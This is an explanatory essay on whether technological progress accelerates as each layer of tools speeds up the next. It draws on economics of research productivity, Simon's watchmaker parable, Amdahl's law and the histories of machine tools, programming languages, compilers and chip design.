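One reason research might get harder is that each generation has more to learn before it can add anything. The economist Benjamin Jones (not the Charles Jones who worked on the feedback equation) developed this argument in *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* (2009). *Is Our Research Productivity In Decline?* (2022) summarises the argument as saying that the success of earlier research makes new research harder. Inventors can respond by studying for longer or by learning a narrower field. Those who specialise need colleagues who have the knowledge they lack.

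Benjamin Jones looked for these responses in the records of American inventors. Each decade, their age at first patent rose by a little over half a year and the average team grew by about 17%. Inventors also became less likely to move between fields. Teams were larger and members more specialised in fields where a new patent built on more layers of earlier ones. In a separate study, Jones found that Nobel laureates and famous inventors made their great discoveries about six years later in life at the end of the twentieth century than at its beginning.

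Other changes could explain some of this. Cheap travel and email make large teams easier to run, and universities may demand longer training than the work requires. The differences between fields are harder to explain this way, because email reached all of them. The burden also depends on more than how much knowledge exists, since a good abstraction layer, such as a compiler, removes some of what researchers must learn. Still, ages and team sizes rose even as researchers acquired computers and searchable databases, so those tools did not remove enough to reverse the trend.

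### Has invention itself declined?

Some researchers have tried to measure the pace of invention by counting important inventions. Jonathan Huebner, a physicist at the US Navy's weapons centre at China Lake, reached the most pessimistic conclusion in *A Possible Declining Trend for Worldwide Innovation* (2005). He took about 7,200 entries from a published history of science and technology and divided the number in each period by world population. The rate peaked in 1873 and had fallen by 2005 to about seven important developments a year per billion people, the same as in 1600.

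Dividing by population makes this a crude measure of inventiveness per person, not of the speed of progress. The rate was about seven important developments per billion people a year in both 1600 and 2005, but the world's yearly total rose from about four to about 45. Most of the people added since 1873 were also born in poor countries, where few had any chance to become inventors. The futurist John Smart replied to Huebner that more and more innovation takes place inside machines, where users and historians don't notice it. Historians also need decades to recognise which inventions were important, so any such list includes too few recent ones. On Huebner's curve, the rate would have fallen to its Dark Ages level by about 2024, which is hard to reconcile with gene editing, mRNA vaccines and large language models.

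Modis, the forecaster who underestimated how far internet use would spread, reached a similar conclusion from a much longer record. In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* (2002), he combined thirteen lists of milestones from the origin of the universe to modern times. He assumed all milestones were equally important, so that shorter gaps meant faster change, and found that an S-curve fitted better than an exponential. On that curve, the rate of change had already peaked and would fall. Kurzweil argued for continuing acceleration using milestone lists that Modis had collected. The lists cannot show which of them is right, because an S-curve is almost indistinguishable from an exponential until it begins to bend, and Modis placed the bend at the end of his data.

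In *Measuring Technological Innovation over the Long Run* (2021), Bryan Kelly and colleagues compared the wording of patents instead of relying on historians' lists. Their index scores a patent highly if its text differs from earlier patents but resembles later ones, which suggests that other inventors built on it. Asterisk reports that the top 5% include the elevator, the typewriter, the telephone and frozen food. By this measure, breakthroughs since 1840 came in waves, with electricity and transport in the 1880s, chemicals and electricity again in the 1920s and 1930s, and computing and communications since the 1980s. This pattern contradicts both a steady decline since 1873 and a steady acceleration. Using the same index, Fort and colleagues found that breakthroughs per research dollar rose, even among listed companies.

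Citations seemed to show the opposite. In *Papers and Patents Are Becoming Less Disruptive over Time* (2023), Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk analysed 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents. Their index is based on the idea that a disruptive work makes its predecessors unnecessary, so that later authors cite it without citing what came before:

CD = (i − j)/(i + j + k)

Here *i* is the number of later works that cite the paper but none of its references, *j* is the number that cite both, and *k* is the number that cite only the references. A paper with i = 10, j = 5 and k = 5 scores 0.25. The index runs from −1 to 1. Its average fell by more than 90% for papers between 1945 and 2010 and by more than 78% for patents between 1980 and 2010. But the number of highly disruptive works stayed about the same while the total number of works rose steeply.

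The formula is very sensitive to missing references. If a database has no record of what a patent cites, *j* and *k* are both zero and the patent gets the maximum score of 1. Park and colleagues used patent data that left out all references to patents from before 1976. This omission affects the oldest patents in the sample most. Jeffrey Macher and colleagues restored the references and found that their absence explained 88% of the fall in disruptive patents. Vincent Holst and colleagues attributed the decline for papers to a similar fault. Park and colleagues replied that a substantial decline remains when they exclude works without recorded references. The evidence that patents have become much less disruptive is now weak, and the dispute over papers is unresolved.

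### Better tools and more researchers

The economy-wide figures already include the benefits of better research tools, from computers to the internet. Even with these tools, it took a 23-fold rise in research effort to produce growth that was, if anything, slightly slower. Without them, effort might well have had to rise even more.

In the same equation, suppose a new tool permanently doubles every researcher's output. The growth rate doubles at first, then gradually falls back to n/(1−φ), because faster progress uses up the easier problems sooner. The lasting gain is in the level of technology, which ends up 2^(1/(1−φ)) times as high as it would otherwise have been. This factor is only 1.3 at the φ of −1.6 in the worked example, but 32 at the φ of 0.8 estimated for chips. A tool can therefore be very valuable in a field like computing without permanently raising its growth rate. For tools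 to keep the growth rate up, such tools would have to keep arriving fast enough to offset the increasing difficulty.

All these estimates come from a period when people did the research, so they are not evidence about whether progress would still need more people if AI systems did that work.

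## Why finished layers could speed the next, and what limits them

Counts of researchers can measure how much earlier technology has helped later research, but not how it helps. Several writers have explained how finished tools speed up work on the next ones, and engineers and economists have found ways this process can slow down.

### The loop in its proponents' words

The computer designer Danny Hillis (1996), in *Close To The Singularity*, said that fast computers "let us design better and faster computers faster". He called the effect autocatalytic, a chemist's term for a reaction whose own product speeds it up.

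Hillis described a version of the loop in which computers evolve programs. To get one that sorted words alphabetically, he had a computer generate random sequences of instructions, keep the 10% that came closest to sorting, recombine them and repeat. Each generation took a few milliseconds. The resulting program was better than any he could have written himself, though he could not explain how it worked. He said people were already using such programs to make faster computers, which would then run the evolution faster.

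Hillis turned to evolution because he doubted that layers of parts would be enough to build a thinking machine. Engineers manage a complicated machine by dividing it into parts and agreeing in advance on how they connect. Hillis thought it would take three hundred years to build a thinking machine this way, because the brain's parts interact in ways that don't follow such divisions. He was largely right about this, since today's language models are produced by training rather than assembled from thousands of separately designed parts.

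Kurzweil stated the loop as a general law, in which people use the more capable methods from one stage of progress to create the next. The cyberneticist Heylighen, in *Accelerating Socio-Technological Evolution*, described two ways efficiency speeds up innovation. People can develop, test and share new ideas with less effort, and they have more time and energy for research. Only the first is feedback from better tools, since the second is a larger research effort, which is what makes growth accelerate in Kurzweil's own model.

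Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect AI to spread slowly, describe much of the same history as a ladder of generality. According to Understanding AI's *Six principles for thinking about AI risk*, which quotes their 2024 book *AI Snake Oil*, each step removed one kind of work. The earliest computing devices did a single job, such as tabulating a census. With general-purpose computers, people could write a new program for each job instead of building a new machine. With machine learning, they no longer had to write the program, only collect examples and choose a learning method. Users of pretrained language models can skip that work too and describe the job in English.

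Narayanan and Kapoor say they don't know how many steps remain, though in 2024 they thought AI was not yet very high on the ladder. The ladder is also poor evidence about speed, because the steps have no clear dates. Census tabulators date from 1890, general-purpose electronic computers from the 1940s and widely used pretrained language models from around 2020. Machine learning could be dated to the late 1950s, when researchers built the first simple neural networks, or to 2012, when much larger ones began to win image-recognition contests. The gap between machine learning and pretrained language models is therefore about sixty years or about eight, depending on the date chosen.

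### Simon's watchmakers

In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), Herbert Simon explained the value of finished parts with a story about two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus. Each makes watches with 1,000 parts, and customers keep telephoning. When Tempus puts down an unfinished watch to answer the phone, it falls to pieces and he has to start again. Hora builds stable groups of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger group, and joins ten of the larger groups into a watch. When he is interrupted, he loses only his work on the current group.

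Suppose there is a 1% chance of a call each time a watchmaker adds a part. To finish an assembly of *n* parts, he needs *n* additions in a row without a call. Counting the wasted ones, this takes on average

(0.99^−n − 1)/0.01

additions. For Tempus, *n* is 1,000 and the result is about 2.3 million. Hora has to complete 111 assemblies of ten, namely 100 small groups, ten larger ones and the watch itself. Each takes him about 10.6 additions, or about 1,170 in all, so he works roughly 2,000 times as fast as Tempus.

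Simon's own estimate was about 4,000 times. He compared the work lost in an interrupted attempt, about 100 parts for Tempus and five for Hora. But nine in ten of Hora's attempts succeed and use all ten parts, so Simon's calculation counts only about half of Hora's work.

The size of the advantage depends on how often the telephone rings.

| Chance of a call per part | Additions per watch, Tempus | Additions per watch, Hora | Tempus's work compared with Hora's |
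|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2.3 million | 1,170 | 2,000 times |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,720 | 1,116 | 1.5 times |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,052 | 1,111 | 0.95 times |

If calls are rarer than about one in 5,000, Tempus is faster, because Hora makes 11% more additions to join his groups together. In engineering, the calls correspond to mistakes, changed requirements and colleagues who leave. Finished layers therefore help most with large projects where something often goes wrong, and they can waste effort on small, reliable ones.

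Simon was mainly interested in biological evolution, and he warned against taking his numbers seriously there. He concluded that complex systems develop much faster if stable intermediate forms exist. In his model, each level of assembly takes about the same time, so the total time depends on the number of levels. With groups of ten, a system ten times as large needs one more level. Size therefore grows tenfold in each equal period, which is very fast but steady. For that rate to rise, each level would have to take less time than the one before, and nothing in the story makes that happen.

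### Combining what already exists

Finished technologies also give inventors more to combine. The economist Brian Arthur and the computer scientist Wolfgang Polak tested this idea in a simulation, which they described in *The Evolution of Technology within a Simple Computer Model* (2004). Their technologies were logic circuits, which turn patterns of ones and zeros into other patterns. Each new circuit combined earlier ones and could become a component of later ones.

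The simulation began with one very simple circuit and a list of useful functions, from basic logic to adding long numbers. At each step the computer wired some existing circuits together at random. If the result performed a function on the list, or did so with fewer parts than an existing circuit, the computer kept it as a component. After about 250,000 steps, some runs had produced a circuit that correctly added two eight-digit binary numbers.

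Random search could not have found that circuit directly. It has 16 inputs and 9 outputs, and the number of possible functions for a circuit of that size has more than 177,000 digits. The computer succeeded because it had already found and kept simpler circuits on the list that were useful in their own right. When Arthur and Polak removed these intermediate functions from the list, the complicated circuits did not appear.

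Arthur explains in *An Experiment in Evolution* that he and Polak chose circuits because a computer could not easily judge whether a combination of, say, papermaking and a chemical process would be useful. That choice limits what the experiment can show about speed, because the computer could test a circuit almost instantly and at almost no cost, whereas people may need years to find out whether a new drug or aircraft works. Progress in the simulation was also uneven, with long quiet periods followed by bursts after a useful component appeared.

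The number of possible combinations rises much faster than the number of components. Ten components make 45 pairs, 20 make 190 and 40 make 780, so doubling the components roughly quadruples the pairs. If a fixed share of pairs led to new technologies each year, the number of new technologies per year would rise roughly with the square of the existing stock. That corresponds to a feedback exponent φ of 2, and growth would accelerate sharply.

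The economist Martin Weitzman built a growth model on such combinations in *Recombinant Growth* (1998). He concluded that growth is limited by the work of turning promising combinations into something usable, because the combinations themselves are so plentiful. For example, if a laboratory can test 100 pairs a year and one in 20 succeeds, it gains five new components a year whether 500 or five million pairs remain untested. It adds the same number each year to a growing stock, so its growth rate falls. In Weitzman's model, society puts a constant share of its output into this work, so testing capacity grows along with the economy and growth settles at a steady rate.

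By this reasoning, a laboratory that already has more combinations than it can test gains little from a tool that only suggests more. Its progress would double if a tool let it run twice as many tests, or picked candidates well enough that one in ten succeeded.

The theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman calls everything that people could make in one step from what they already have the "adjacent possible". With the economist Roger Koppl and others, he used the idea to model the number of different goods, *M*. In a simple version, the number after the next step is

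M(t+1) = M(t) + α·C(M,1) + α²·C(M,2) + α³·C(M,3) + …

C(M,i) is the number of ways to choose *i* goods out of *M*. The first term covers improvements to a single good. The small number α makes larger combinations less likely to work. The added terms sum to (1 + α)^M − 1. If α is 0.01 and there are ten goods at the start, there are about 30 after 100 steps, about 115 after 200, about 540 after 240, about 2,500 after 242, and more than ten billion after 243.

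Koppl and his co-authors use this pattern to explain why income barely changed for most of history and then rose steeply with the Industrial Revolution. They argue that the rise needed no special cause, because the number of possible combinations had been growing all along. But the explosion depends on people trying every combination at every step. With 540 goods, there are already about 380 billion ways to choose five of them. Weitzman's limit would take effect long before the last few steps, so the equation is a better description of how fast opportunities multiply than of how fast people can use them.

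### When each layer arrives sooner

A simple model, which is an illustration and not a published result, extends the earlier example of layers that double their builders' speed. Each finished layer lets people build *s* times as fast, but the next layer is *d* times as difficult. With the same number of people at work, each layer takes *d/s* times as long as the previous one. The time per layer therefore shrinks only if *s* is greater than *d*, which is the counterpart of φ being above 1.

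If the first layer takes 20 years and each later layer takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many layers fit within 40 years. If each takes 90% as long, they fit within 200 years, and if each takes 99% as long, within 2,000 years. Small errors in estimating *s* or *d* therefore change the forecast greatly.

Now suppose every layer also requires two years that no tool can shorten, perhaps because users need that long to find its faults before anyone can safely build on it.

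| Layer | Building time, no delay | Finished in year | Building time plus delay | Finished in year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 years | 20 | 22 years | 22 |
| 2 | 10 years | 30 | 12 years | 34 |
| 3 | 5 years | 35 | 7 years | 41 |
| 4 | 2.5 years | 37.5 | 4.5 years | 45.5 |
| 5 | 1.25 years | 38.75 | 3.25 years | 48.75 |
| 10 | 2 weeks | just under 40 | just over 2 years | just under 60 |

For the first three layers, the two columns of building times look similar and both show clear acceleration. After that, the delay increasingly determines the pace. From about the tenth layer on, a new layer arrives every two years, which is far faster than one every 20 years, but the pace is steady. Halving the building time again would then make no noticeable difference, but cutting the delay to one year would double the pace.

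The acceleration can also fade even without any delay, because *s* and *d* can change. If every layer is 1.3 times as difficult as the last, while the speed gains are 2, 1.5 and then 1.2, the building times fall from 20 years to 13 and then 11, but rise to 12 for the fourth layer. An observer who saw only the first three layers would reasonably conclude that the loop was speeding up.

### Steps that the tools leave slow

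The computer architect Gene Amdahl gave a simple rule in 1967 for how far one slow step holds back the rest. He was concerned with computers that divide a calculation among several processors, but the rule applies to any sequence of work. If a tool makes a share *p* of the work *k* times as fast, the whole becomes

1/((1 − p) + p/k)

times as fast. Suppose coding takes 30% of the time on a software project, and the rest goes on deciding what to build, testing it and getting it approved. Doubling the speed of coding makes the whole project 1.18 times as fast, and a tenfold gain makes it 1.37 times as fast. Even if coding took no time at all, the project would be only 1.43 times as fast, so a year's work would still take about eight and a half months.

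A tool would have to save 90% of the original time to make the whole project ten times as fast, and 99% to make it a hundred times as fast. Tools that automate most of a process can therefore have a modest effect for years, until someone automates the last few steps and the gain suddenly becomes large.

If machines did nine-tenths of the work in AI research almost instantly and people did the rest, the human part would take up nearly all the remaining time. Automating that part would then bring the largest gain. This is a problem for the argument in Understanding AI that by the time an AI system matches a human researcher, developers may have automated so much of AI research that there is little left to speed up.

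Amdahl's law also assumes that the project stays the same. The computer scientist John Gustafson objected in 1988 that users with a faster computer usually take on larger problems. Likewise, programmers who can get code with almost no effort may write far more tests, or try five designs and keep the best. If simulation can replace some slow physical tests, easier coding also shortens steps that used to involve no coding. The limit of 1.43 therefore holds for a fixed list of steps, but less firmly for a team that can reorganise its work.

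Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied similar reasoning to whole economies in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017). They treated both production and research as collections of tasks, some done by machines and some by people. As in Nordhaus's model, the slowly improving parts hold back growth if the elasticity of substitution, here between tasks, is below 1. At an elasticity of one half, their formula has the same form as Amdahl's law.

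Rapid improvement in a technology can make it less important to growth. Farming is the usual historical example. About 40% of American workers were in agriculture in 1900, compared with less than 2% today. Farms became so productive that food now takes a much smaller share of income, so doubling farm productivity again would do little for total output.

In models by Aghion and his co-authors, growth can accelerate without limit under some assumptions if machines can do every task needed to produce new ideas. If even one essential task remains slow and nothing can substitute for it, growth eventually depends on that task. If people automate a constant share of the remaining tasks each year, growth can stay steady, which may describe much of the period since the Industrial Revolution. Supporters and critics of the loop can therefore accept the same model and disagree only about whether AI will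 be able to do the last tasks.

### Essential complexity and leaky abstractions

Fred Brooks, the engineer who managed the development of IBM's System/360 operating system in the 1960s, argued that better tools would not remove the slow part of programming, because that part is the substance of the work. His essay *No Silver Bullet* (1986) divides the difficulty of programming into accidental and essential complexity. Accidental complexity comes from awkward tools, such as having to write in machine code instead of a convenient language. Essential complexity comes from the problem itself, such as working out what a payroll system should do when someone changes jobs, countries and tax status in the same month.

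Compilers had already removed much of the accidental work, so Brooks expected smaller gains from later tools. He pointed out that removing all the remaining accidental work could bring a tenfold gain only if that work made up more than nine-tenths of the total. He predicted that no single development would bring a tenfold improvement in productivity, reliability or simplicity within a decade, according to IDEO's *Management Strategies for Normal Technologies*.

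His prediction applies only to single tools, so four tools that each double productivity could together give a sixteenfold gain without contradicting it. Essential complexity slows progress only as long as people have to deal with it themselves. If an AI system could question the payroll staff, find the conflicting rules and propose a design, it would speed up the part of the work that Brooks thought tools could not help with.

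Brooks is also known for the rule that adding people to a late software project makes it later. IDEO quotes his reason, which is that people can replace months only when they can divide a task without needing to communicate. Doubling a team from 10 people to 20 raises the number of pairs who might have to talk from 45 to 190, just as adding ideas multiplies the ways to combine them. Abstraction layers help because teams that have agreed on how their parts connect can mostly work separately.

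But layers don't hide everything beneath them. In 2002 the programmer Joel Spolsky called this the law of leaky abstractions, claiming that every abstraction of any complexity leaks to some degree. One of his examples is the software that delivers messages reliably over the internet. The network beneath it can lose or reorder pieces of data, so the software checks what has arrived and resends what is missing. An application programmer can ignore this until someone damages a cable and resending no longer helps. Spolsky concluded that abstractions save time working but not time learning, because people still have to understand the lower layers when something goes wrong.

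These problems can add up as layers accumulate. If each layer fails to hide a problem in one task out of 100, and the failures are independent, a programmer runs into such a problem in about 10% of tasks when working on top of ten layers, and in about 40% when working on top of 50. In the layer model, more frequent problems would raise *d*, the extra difficulty of building the next layer. But old layers become more reliable as users find and fix their faults, and few programmers today have to correct a compiler's mistakes. Leaks are therefore most likely to slow the loop when people build new layers faster than they can make the old ones dependable.

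### Limits outside the technology

Some delays come from outside the technology itself. In their guide to AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect self-improving AI to lead to superintelligence, because better technical design cannot remove external bottlenecks to building and deploying powerful AI. In his slides *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan adds that progress can also slow before adoption begins, because researchers tend to crowd into the same methods and developers struggle to make capable models reliable.

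Slow adoption can also delay invention. Narayanan argues that AI has largely finished learning from the internet and now has to learn by doing, which it cannot do until people use it. His main example is self-driving cars. Understanding AI reports that Waymo worked for more than a decade before it could launch its first driverless taxi service, because engineers cannot deal with rare situations until they occur on the road. More data of another kind would not have helped.

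This argument is strongest where checking an answer requires people or physical experiments. In programming and much of mathematics, a computer can check an answer within seconds, and developers already train models on many tasks that can be checked this way. The delay between layers could therefore be very short for AI that writes software and years long for AI that designs medical treatments.

A loop also has to pay for itself. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* (Am I Stronger Yet?) gives the example of an efficiency improvement that saves $300,000 a year but takes more than 16 years to repay its research cost, which leaves no money for a larger second round. The result depends on scale, though, because a company with a computing bill a hundred times as large would save a hundred times as much from the same percentage improvement.

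Am I Stronger Yet? also observes that teachers learn from other teachers without setting off runaway growth in the quality of teaching, and that chips have long run the software that engineers use to design better chips. The chip example is the better one because a better chip design remains available to everyone who works on the next, while teachers have to start again with each new class. Chips have improved extremely fast with help from earlier chips, but not at an ever-rising rate.

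### Is there a natural stopping point?

The arithmetic of combinations supports the claim that the loop has no natural stopping point, if it means only that people will not run out of things to invent. Individual methods do reach their limits, as Kurzweil accepts, and a successor may not be ready in time. But nobody has identified a layer beyond which no further tools are possible.

The claim that acceleration has no natural stopping point is much harder to defend. Acceleration can continue only if every new layer saves more work than it adds and every delay shrinks along with the building time.

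Kurzweil recognises that human thinking would become a bottleneck, and he expects machine intelligence to remove it. He imagines a thousand scientists who each think a thousand times as fast as people do now, so that one year is like a millennium. By Amdahl's law, that holds only if they spend all their time thinking. If 1% of today's research time is spent waiting for experiments that can't be sped up, they would work about 91 times as fast. If waiting takes 10%, they would work about ten times as fast, and even infinitely fast thinking would barely improve on that.

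A loop with such a limit could still bring more change in a decade than people have seen in a century. It would stop accelerating once most of the remaining time was spent waiting, and its pace would then depend on how long it takes to run a chemical reaction, grow a crop or complete a clinical trial.

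## Layers in machine tools, programming and chip design

For decades, toolmakers, programmers and chip designers have used each layer of tools to build the next. In each field, we can ask what a new layer let people stop handling, how much faster they then worked, whether they used it to build the next layer, and which parts of the job stayed slow.

### Machine tools and standard screws

A lathe spins a piece of metal against a cutting tool. Around 1797, the London engineer Henry Maudslay built a lathe with a sliding holder for the tool, which most turners still guided by hand. A long lead screw moved the holder along the workpiece. Today in Science History's *Henry Maudslay*, a chapter from a 1916 history of toolmakers, describes how he soon added interchangeable gears. The lead screw on his lathe of about 1800 had 30 threads to the inch, so each turn moved the tool a thirtieth of an inch.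 If the gears turned the workpiece twice for each turn of the lead screw, the tool cut 60 threads to the inch. An operator could change the thread by swapping gears and no longer needed a steady hand.

Most of the parts in Maudslay's screw-cutting lathe were old. Edwin Battison's *Screw-Thread Cutting by the Master-Screw Method since 1480* describes a 1483 drawing of a screw-cutting lathe that already had the slides often credited to Maudslay. Maudslay combined the slides, lead screw and gears in a machine accurate enough for other engineers to build on. A historian could therefore date this layer to the fifteenth century or to about 1800.

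Maudslay's workshop made tools more accurate than the ones it started with by selecting and checking its work. He cut hundreds of screws by pressing an angled knife against turning cylinders of wood and soft metal, and used the best of them to build his first lathe. To make flat surfaces, his men rubbed three metal plates against one another and scraped off the high spots. Three plates can all fit one another only if they are flat, whereas two can also fit if one is slightly domed and the other slightly hollow.

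The best labour figures come from the machines that Maudslay built between 1800 and 1808 to make pulley blocks for the Royal Navy. Ten unskilled men using them did the work of 110 skilled men. This elevenfold gain was for a single standard product that the navy needed in enormous numbers, and it came only after eight years of building machines.

Maudslay's lathes helped produce their successors. His firm built nearly all its own lathes, and the engineers he trained took his methods elsewhere. In 1817 one of them, Richard Roberts, built a lathe whose solid construction kept it accurate under load, according to the Science Museum Group's *Richard Roberts' Original slide lathe*. Another, James Nasmyth, started his own business by building a lathe and then a planer, which cuts flat surfaces. He used both to make boring and drilling machines.

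Standard screws were also a layer, though an agreement rather than a machine. In Maudslay's youth, each bolt fitted only its own nut, and workmen had to mark the pairs. He standardised the threads in his own shop, and in 1841 his former employee Joseph Whitworth proposed what became the world's first national standard. An engineer could then order a bolt by its size without knowing who had made the nut. But agreements spread slowly. The United States adopted a different thread in the 1860s, and it settled on a common one with Britain only in the late 1940s.

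### How one industry's tools served the next

The best-known account of how machine tools spread is Rosenberg's *Technological Change in the Machine Tool Industry, 1840–1910* (1963). Industries that sold different products needed the same few operations, such as turning, milling and grinding metal, so a tool developed for one could serve another. American gunmakers developed milling machines and turret lathes, which hold several cutting tools on a revolving head, and sewing-machine makers adopted and improved both. The earliest bicycles in both the United States and England came from sewing-machine factories.

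Each new industry paid for improvements in machine tools that other industries could use. Bicycle makers, for example, needed new turret lathes to form wheel hubs, and locomotive builders later used these lathes to make crankpins. Bicycles also needed ball bearings with balls that were almost perfectly round and identical in size, which only grinding machines could make. After 1900, carmakers bought 25% to 30% of all machine tools.

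In *Understanding Machine Tool Development in the United States*, Thomson (2010) follows this process inside one company, Brown and Sharpe of Providence, Rhode Island. The company had a contract to make sewing machines, and most of its important machine tools began as solutions to problems in its own or a neighbour's workshop. For example, a nearby gun factory was still making twist drills by hand and asked for a machine to do it. Brown and Sharpe built a milling machine versatile enough for almost any toolroom. Knowledge also spread as people changed jobs. Almost 70% of the 106 prominent Brown and Sharpe workers Thomson identified left for other firms.

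Lathe invention increased, but its growth rate fell. By Thomson's count, Americans patented fewer than one metalworking lathe a year between 1836 and 1846, about 25 a year in 1870–71 and about 92 a year in 1920–21. The yearly number grew more than thirtyfold in the first three decades or so but less than fourfold in the next fifty years, when it doubled about every 26 years. Employment in machinery making grew faster than that, so the number of lathe patents a year per thousand workers fell from about 0.3 around 1870 to 0.12 around 1920. Patents are a rough measure of progress, and lathes were an old technology by then, so inventors may have moved on to grinding machines or other tools. But there is no sign in these figures that each generation of lathes made the next easier to invent.

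Adoption was also slow. In 1820, some twenty years after Maudslay's first lathes, machinists in Philadelphia knew nothing of such machines. According to the Centre for History and Economics at Cambridge, mass-producing sewing machines and bicycles was still a considerable technical challenge in the late nineteenth century. A survey found that about 40% of American metalworking equipment in 1930 was at least ten years old. A good lathe lasts decades, so factory owners had little reason to replace one just because a better model existed.

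### From machine code to FORTRAN

The first programmers of stored-program computers wrote machine code, the numbers that a processor treats as instructions. Assembly language replaced the numbers with short names, which a program called an assembler translated back. Programmers no longer had to remember codes or recalculate memory addresses after every change, but they still had to specify each small step.

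Grace Hopper, a mathematician at the computer maker Remington Rand, completed her first compiler in 1952. Programmers listed the ready-made routines they wanted, and the computer fetched them from tape and joined them into a program. *The History of FORTRAN I, II, and III* (Backus, 1981) describes the early form of her group's later A-2 compiler as largely a "subroutine-fixer", less convenient than many rival systems. John Backus had led a competing project at IBM, but his description is fair, because A-2's users still had to assemble routines, while FORTRAN's users could write a formula and let the computer work out the steps.

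Programmers in 1954 doubted that such a system could work well. Earlier systems had made computers run five to ten times slower, mainly because the machines needed long routines for arithmetic with decimal fractions. IBM's new 704 computer had circuits for that arithmetic, so any waste in the translated program would be obvious. Backus feared that few people would use FORTRAN if its programs ran only half as fast as handwritten ones, and his team put most of its work into making those programs efficient.

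Backus, Beeber and colleagues (1957) designed FORTRAN to cut the work of coding and debugging to less than a fifth of what it had been. In *The FORTRAN Automatic Coding System*, they reported that experience had confirmed their expectations. In one job they described, a programmer who had taken a one-day course and spent some time with the manual wrote 47 FORTRAN statements in four hours. The computer translated them into about 1,000 instructions in six minutes. The program contained one mistake, which he found and corrected. He estimated that coding it by hand might have taken three days, plus time for debugging, and would not have made it run appreciably faster.

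If we count a day as eight hours, that is a sixfold gain in coding speed. Backus and colleagues warned that a single case chosen by a system's own developers is seldom a good measure of its usefulness, and the three days were only an estimate. Still, the gain is plausible because one FORTRAN statement replaced about 21 machine instructions.

The saving on a whole project was smaller because, as in Amdahl's law, FORTRAN left other costs unchanged. Backus estimated that programming and debugging accounted for as much as three-quarters of the cost of running a computer centre. If FORTRAN cut all of that to a fifth, the total would fall to 40% of its former level, a 2.5-fold reduction.

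Other work stayed slow. Programmers still had to work out what the program should do, and they had to retranslate the whole program after each correction. At General Motors, retranslating usually cost too much for programs of more than 300 to 400 statements, according to the *Transcript of Question and Answer Section* from a 1978 conference on the history of programming languages. FORTRAN II largely removed the problem by letting users divide a program into pieces. The original FORTRAN compiler took 18 person-years to build, and for more than two years the team kept expecting to finish it within about six months.

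### Languages, libraries and rented computers

C, which Dennis Ritchie developed at Bell Labs around 1972, let programmers write even an operating system without tying most of it to one processor. They still had to manage the computer's memory themselves, which later languages such as Java and Python do automatically. Libraries of ready-made code let programmers add a payment form or a map without knowing how it works. After Amazon launched its cloud services in 2006, they could rent a server within minutes instead of buying and installing one.

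Studies of programming languages have found large productivity gains, though smaller than the languages' advocates often claim. In *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), Fred Brooks compared programmers' output on several large projects. The team that built the Multics operating system at MIT produced about 1,200 finished lines per person per year in the high-level language PL/I. Other teams wrote about as many lines in assembly language, but each PL/I line did the work of three to five assembly instructions. Brooks concluded that a suitable language could raise productivity as much as fivefold.

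Lutz Prechelt's *An Empirical Comparison of Seven Programming Languages* (2000) examined 80 programs written to the same specification for turning telephone numbers into words. Programmers using Perl, Python, Rexx or Tcl took no more than half the time of those using C, C++ or Java, and their programs were about half as long. But the programmers using the first four languages were volunteers who reported their own hours. Differences between programmers were also, on average, at least as large as differences between languages.

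Together, these studies suggest a gain of three to five times from the first high-level languages and perhaps another doubling over the following decades. By these estimates the gain per layer shrank, but they leave out most of what libraries contributed. Prechelt's task was small and self-contained. On a larger task, such as writing a program that displays a street map, a programmer in 2000 with a good library would have been far ahead of one in 1960, whatever languages they used.

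Tim O'Reilly, a publisher of programming books, points out that each of these changes increased the number of programmers. Easier programming made software cheaper, and people wanted more of it. By his estimate, a few programmers write compilers, thousands write popular libraries for the web language JavaScript, and tens of millions write the applications that run on top. Most people who use a new layer are therefore not building the next one.

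### Compilers that compile themselves

Backus's team had to write the first FORTRAN compiler without a compiler. Corrado Böhm had already described a way around this in 1954, with a compiler written in the language it translates. In 1962, Timothy Hart and Michael Levin at MIT wrote a Lisp compiler in Lisp. They first ran the compiler on an existing program that executed Lisp slowly, and had the compiler translate its own text into fast machine code.

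A compiler can become faster by translating its own source code, but the improvement soon stops. Suppose programmers write a new version of a compiler that makes every program it translates run 20% faster. They translate it with the old compiler, so the first copy produces fast programs but runs slowly itself. They then use that copy to translate the same source code again, and the second copy also runs 20% faster. A third round produces a copy identical to the second, because the first and second copies apply the same rules to the same source code. The developers of GCC, a widely used free compiler, check for this match to catch errors.

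A self-compiling compiler lets its developers work in a convenient language, but repeatedly recompiling it with itself adds nothing until somebody thinks of a better way to translate programs. Such ideas have come slowly. In 1998 the computer scientist Todd Proebsting roughly estimated that about 36 years of research on making compiled programs faster had sped them up about fourfold, a doubling every 18 years. His estimate covers only how fast programs run.

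### Chip design

Chip design is the clearest closed loop of the three, because engineers use existing computers to design the processors for new ones. In *Technological change in ICT in light of ideas first learned*, Bresnahan (2019) applies Rosenberg's analysis of machine tools to computing and notes that the main customers in some computing markets are technologists themselves.

In the 1970s, a chip designer had to know a great deal about the factory. Each manufacturing process had its own long list of rules about how narrow a wire could be and how close it could run to the next. Carver Mead of the California Institute of Technology and Lynn Conway of the research centre Xerox PARC replaced these lists with a short set of rules in *Introduction to VLSI Systems* (1980). They expressed every distance as a multiple of one length, λ (lambda), which depended on the factory's precision. A metal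 wire, for example, had to be at least 3λ wide and 3λ from its neighbour, or 7.5 micrometres if λ was 2.5 micrometres. If a better factory halved λ, the same drawing would still work and the chip would take up a quarter of the area. Chips designed this way wasted some space, because the rules had to suit many factories and so were not tailored to the best features of any one.

In late 1979, Conway's group tested the method on a large scale. More than a hundred students and researchers sent in 82 designs over the Arpanet, the internet's forerunner. The group combined the designs to share the cost of manufacture, and about a month later the designers had working samples to test. Students could now design chips that would previously have needed an industrial team. At Berkeley, a group of them designed a simple, fast processor called RISC I. Sun Microsystems based its SPARC processors on the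 Berkeley work, and by the 1990s engineers were using Sun computers with SPARC processors to design new chips.

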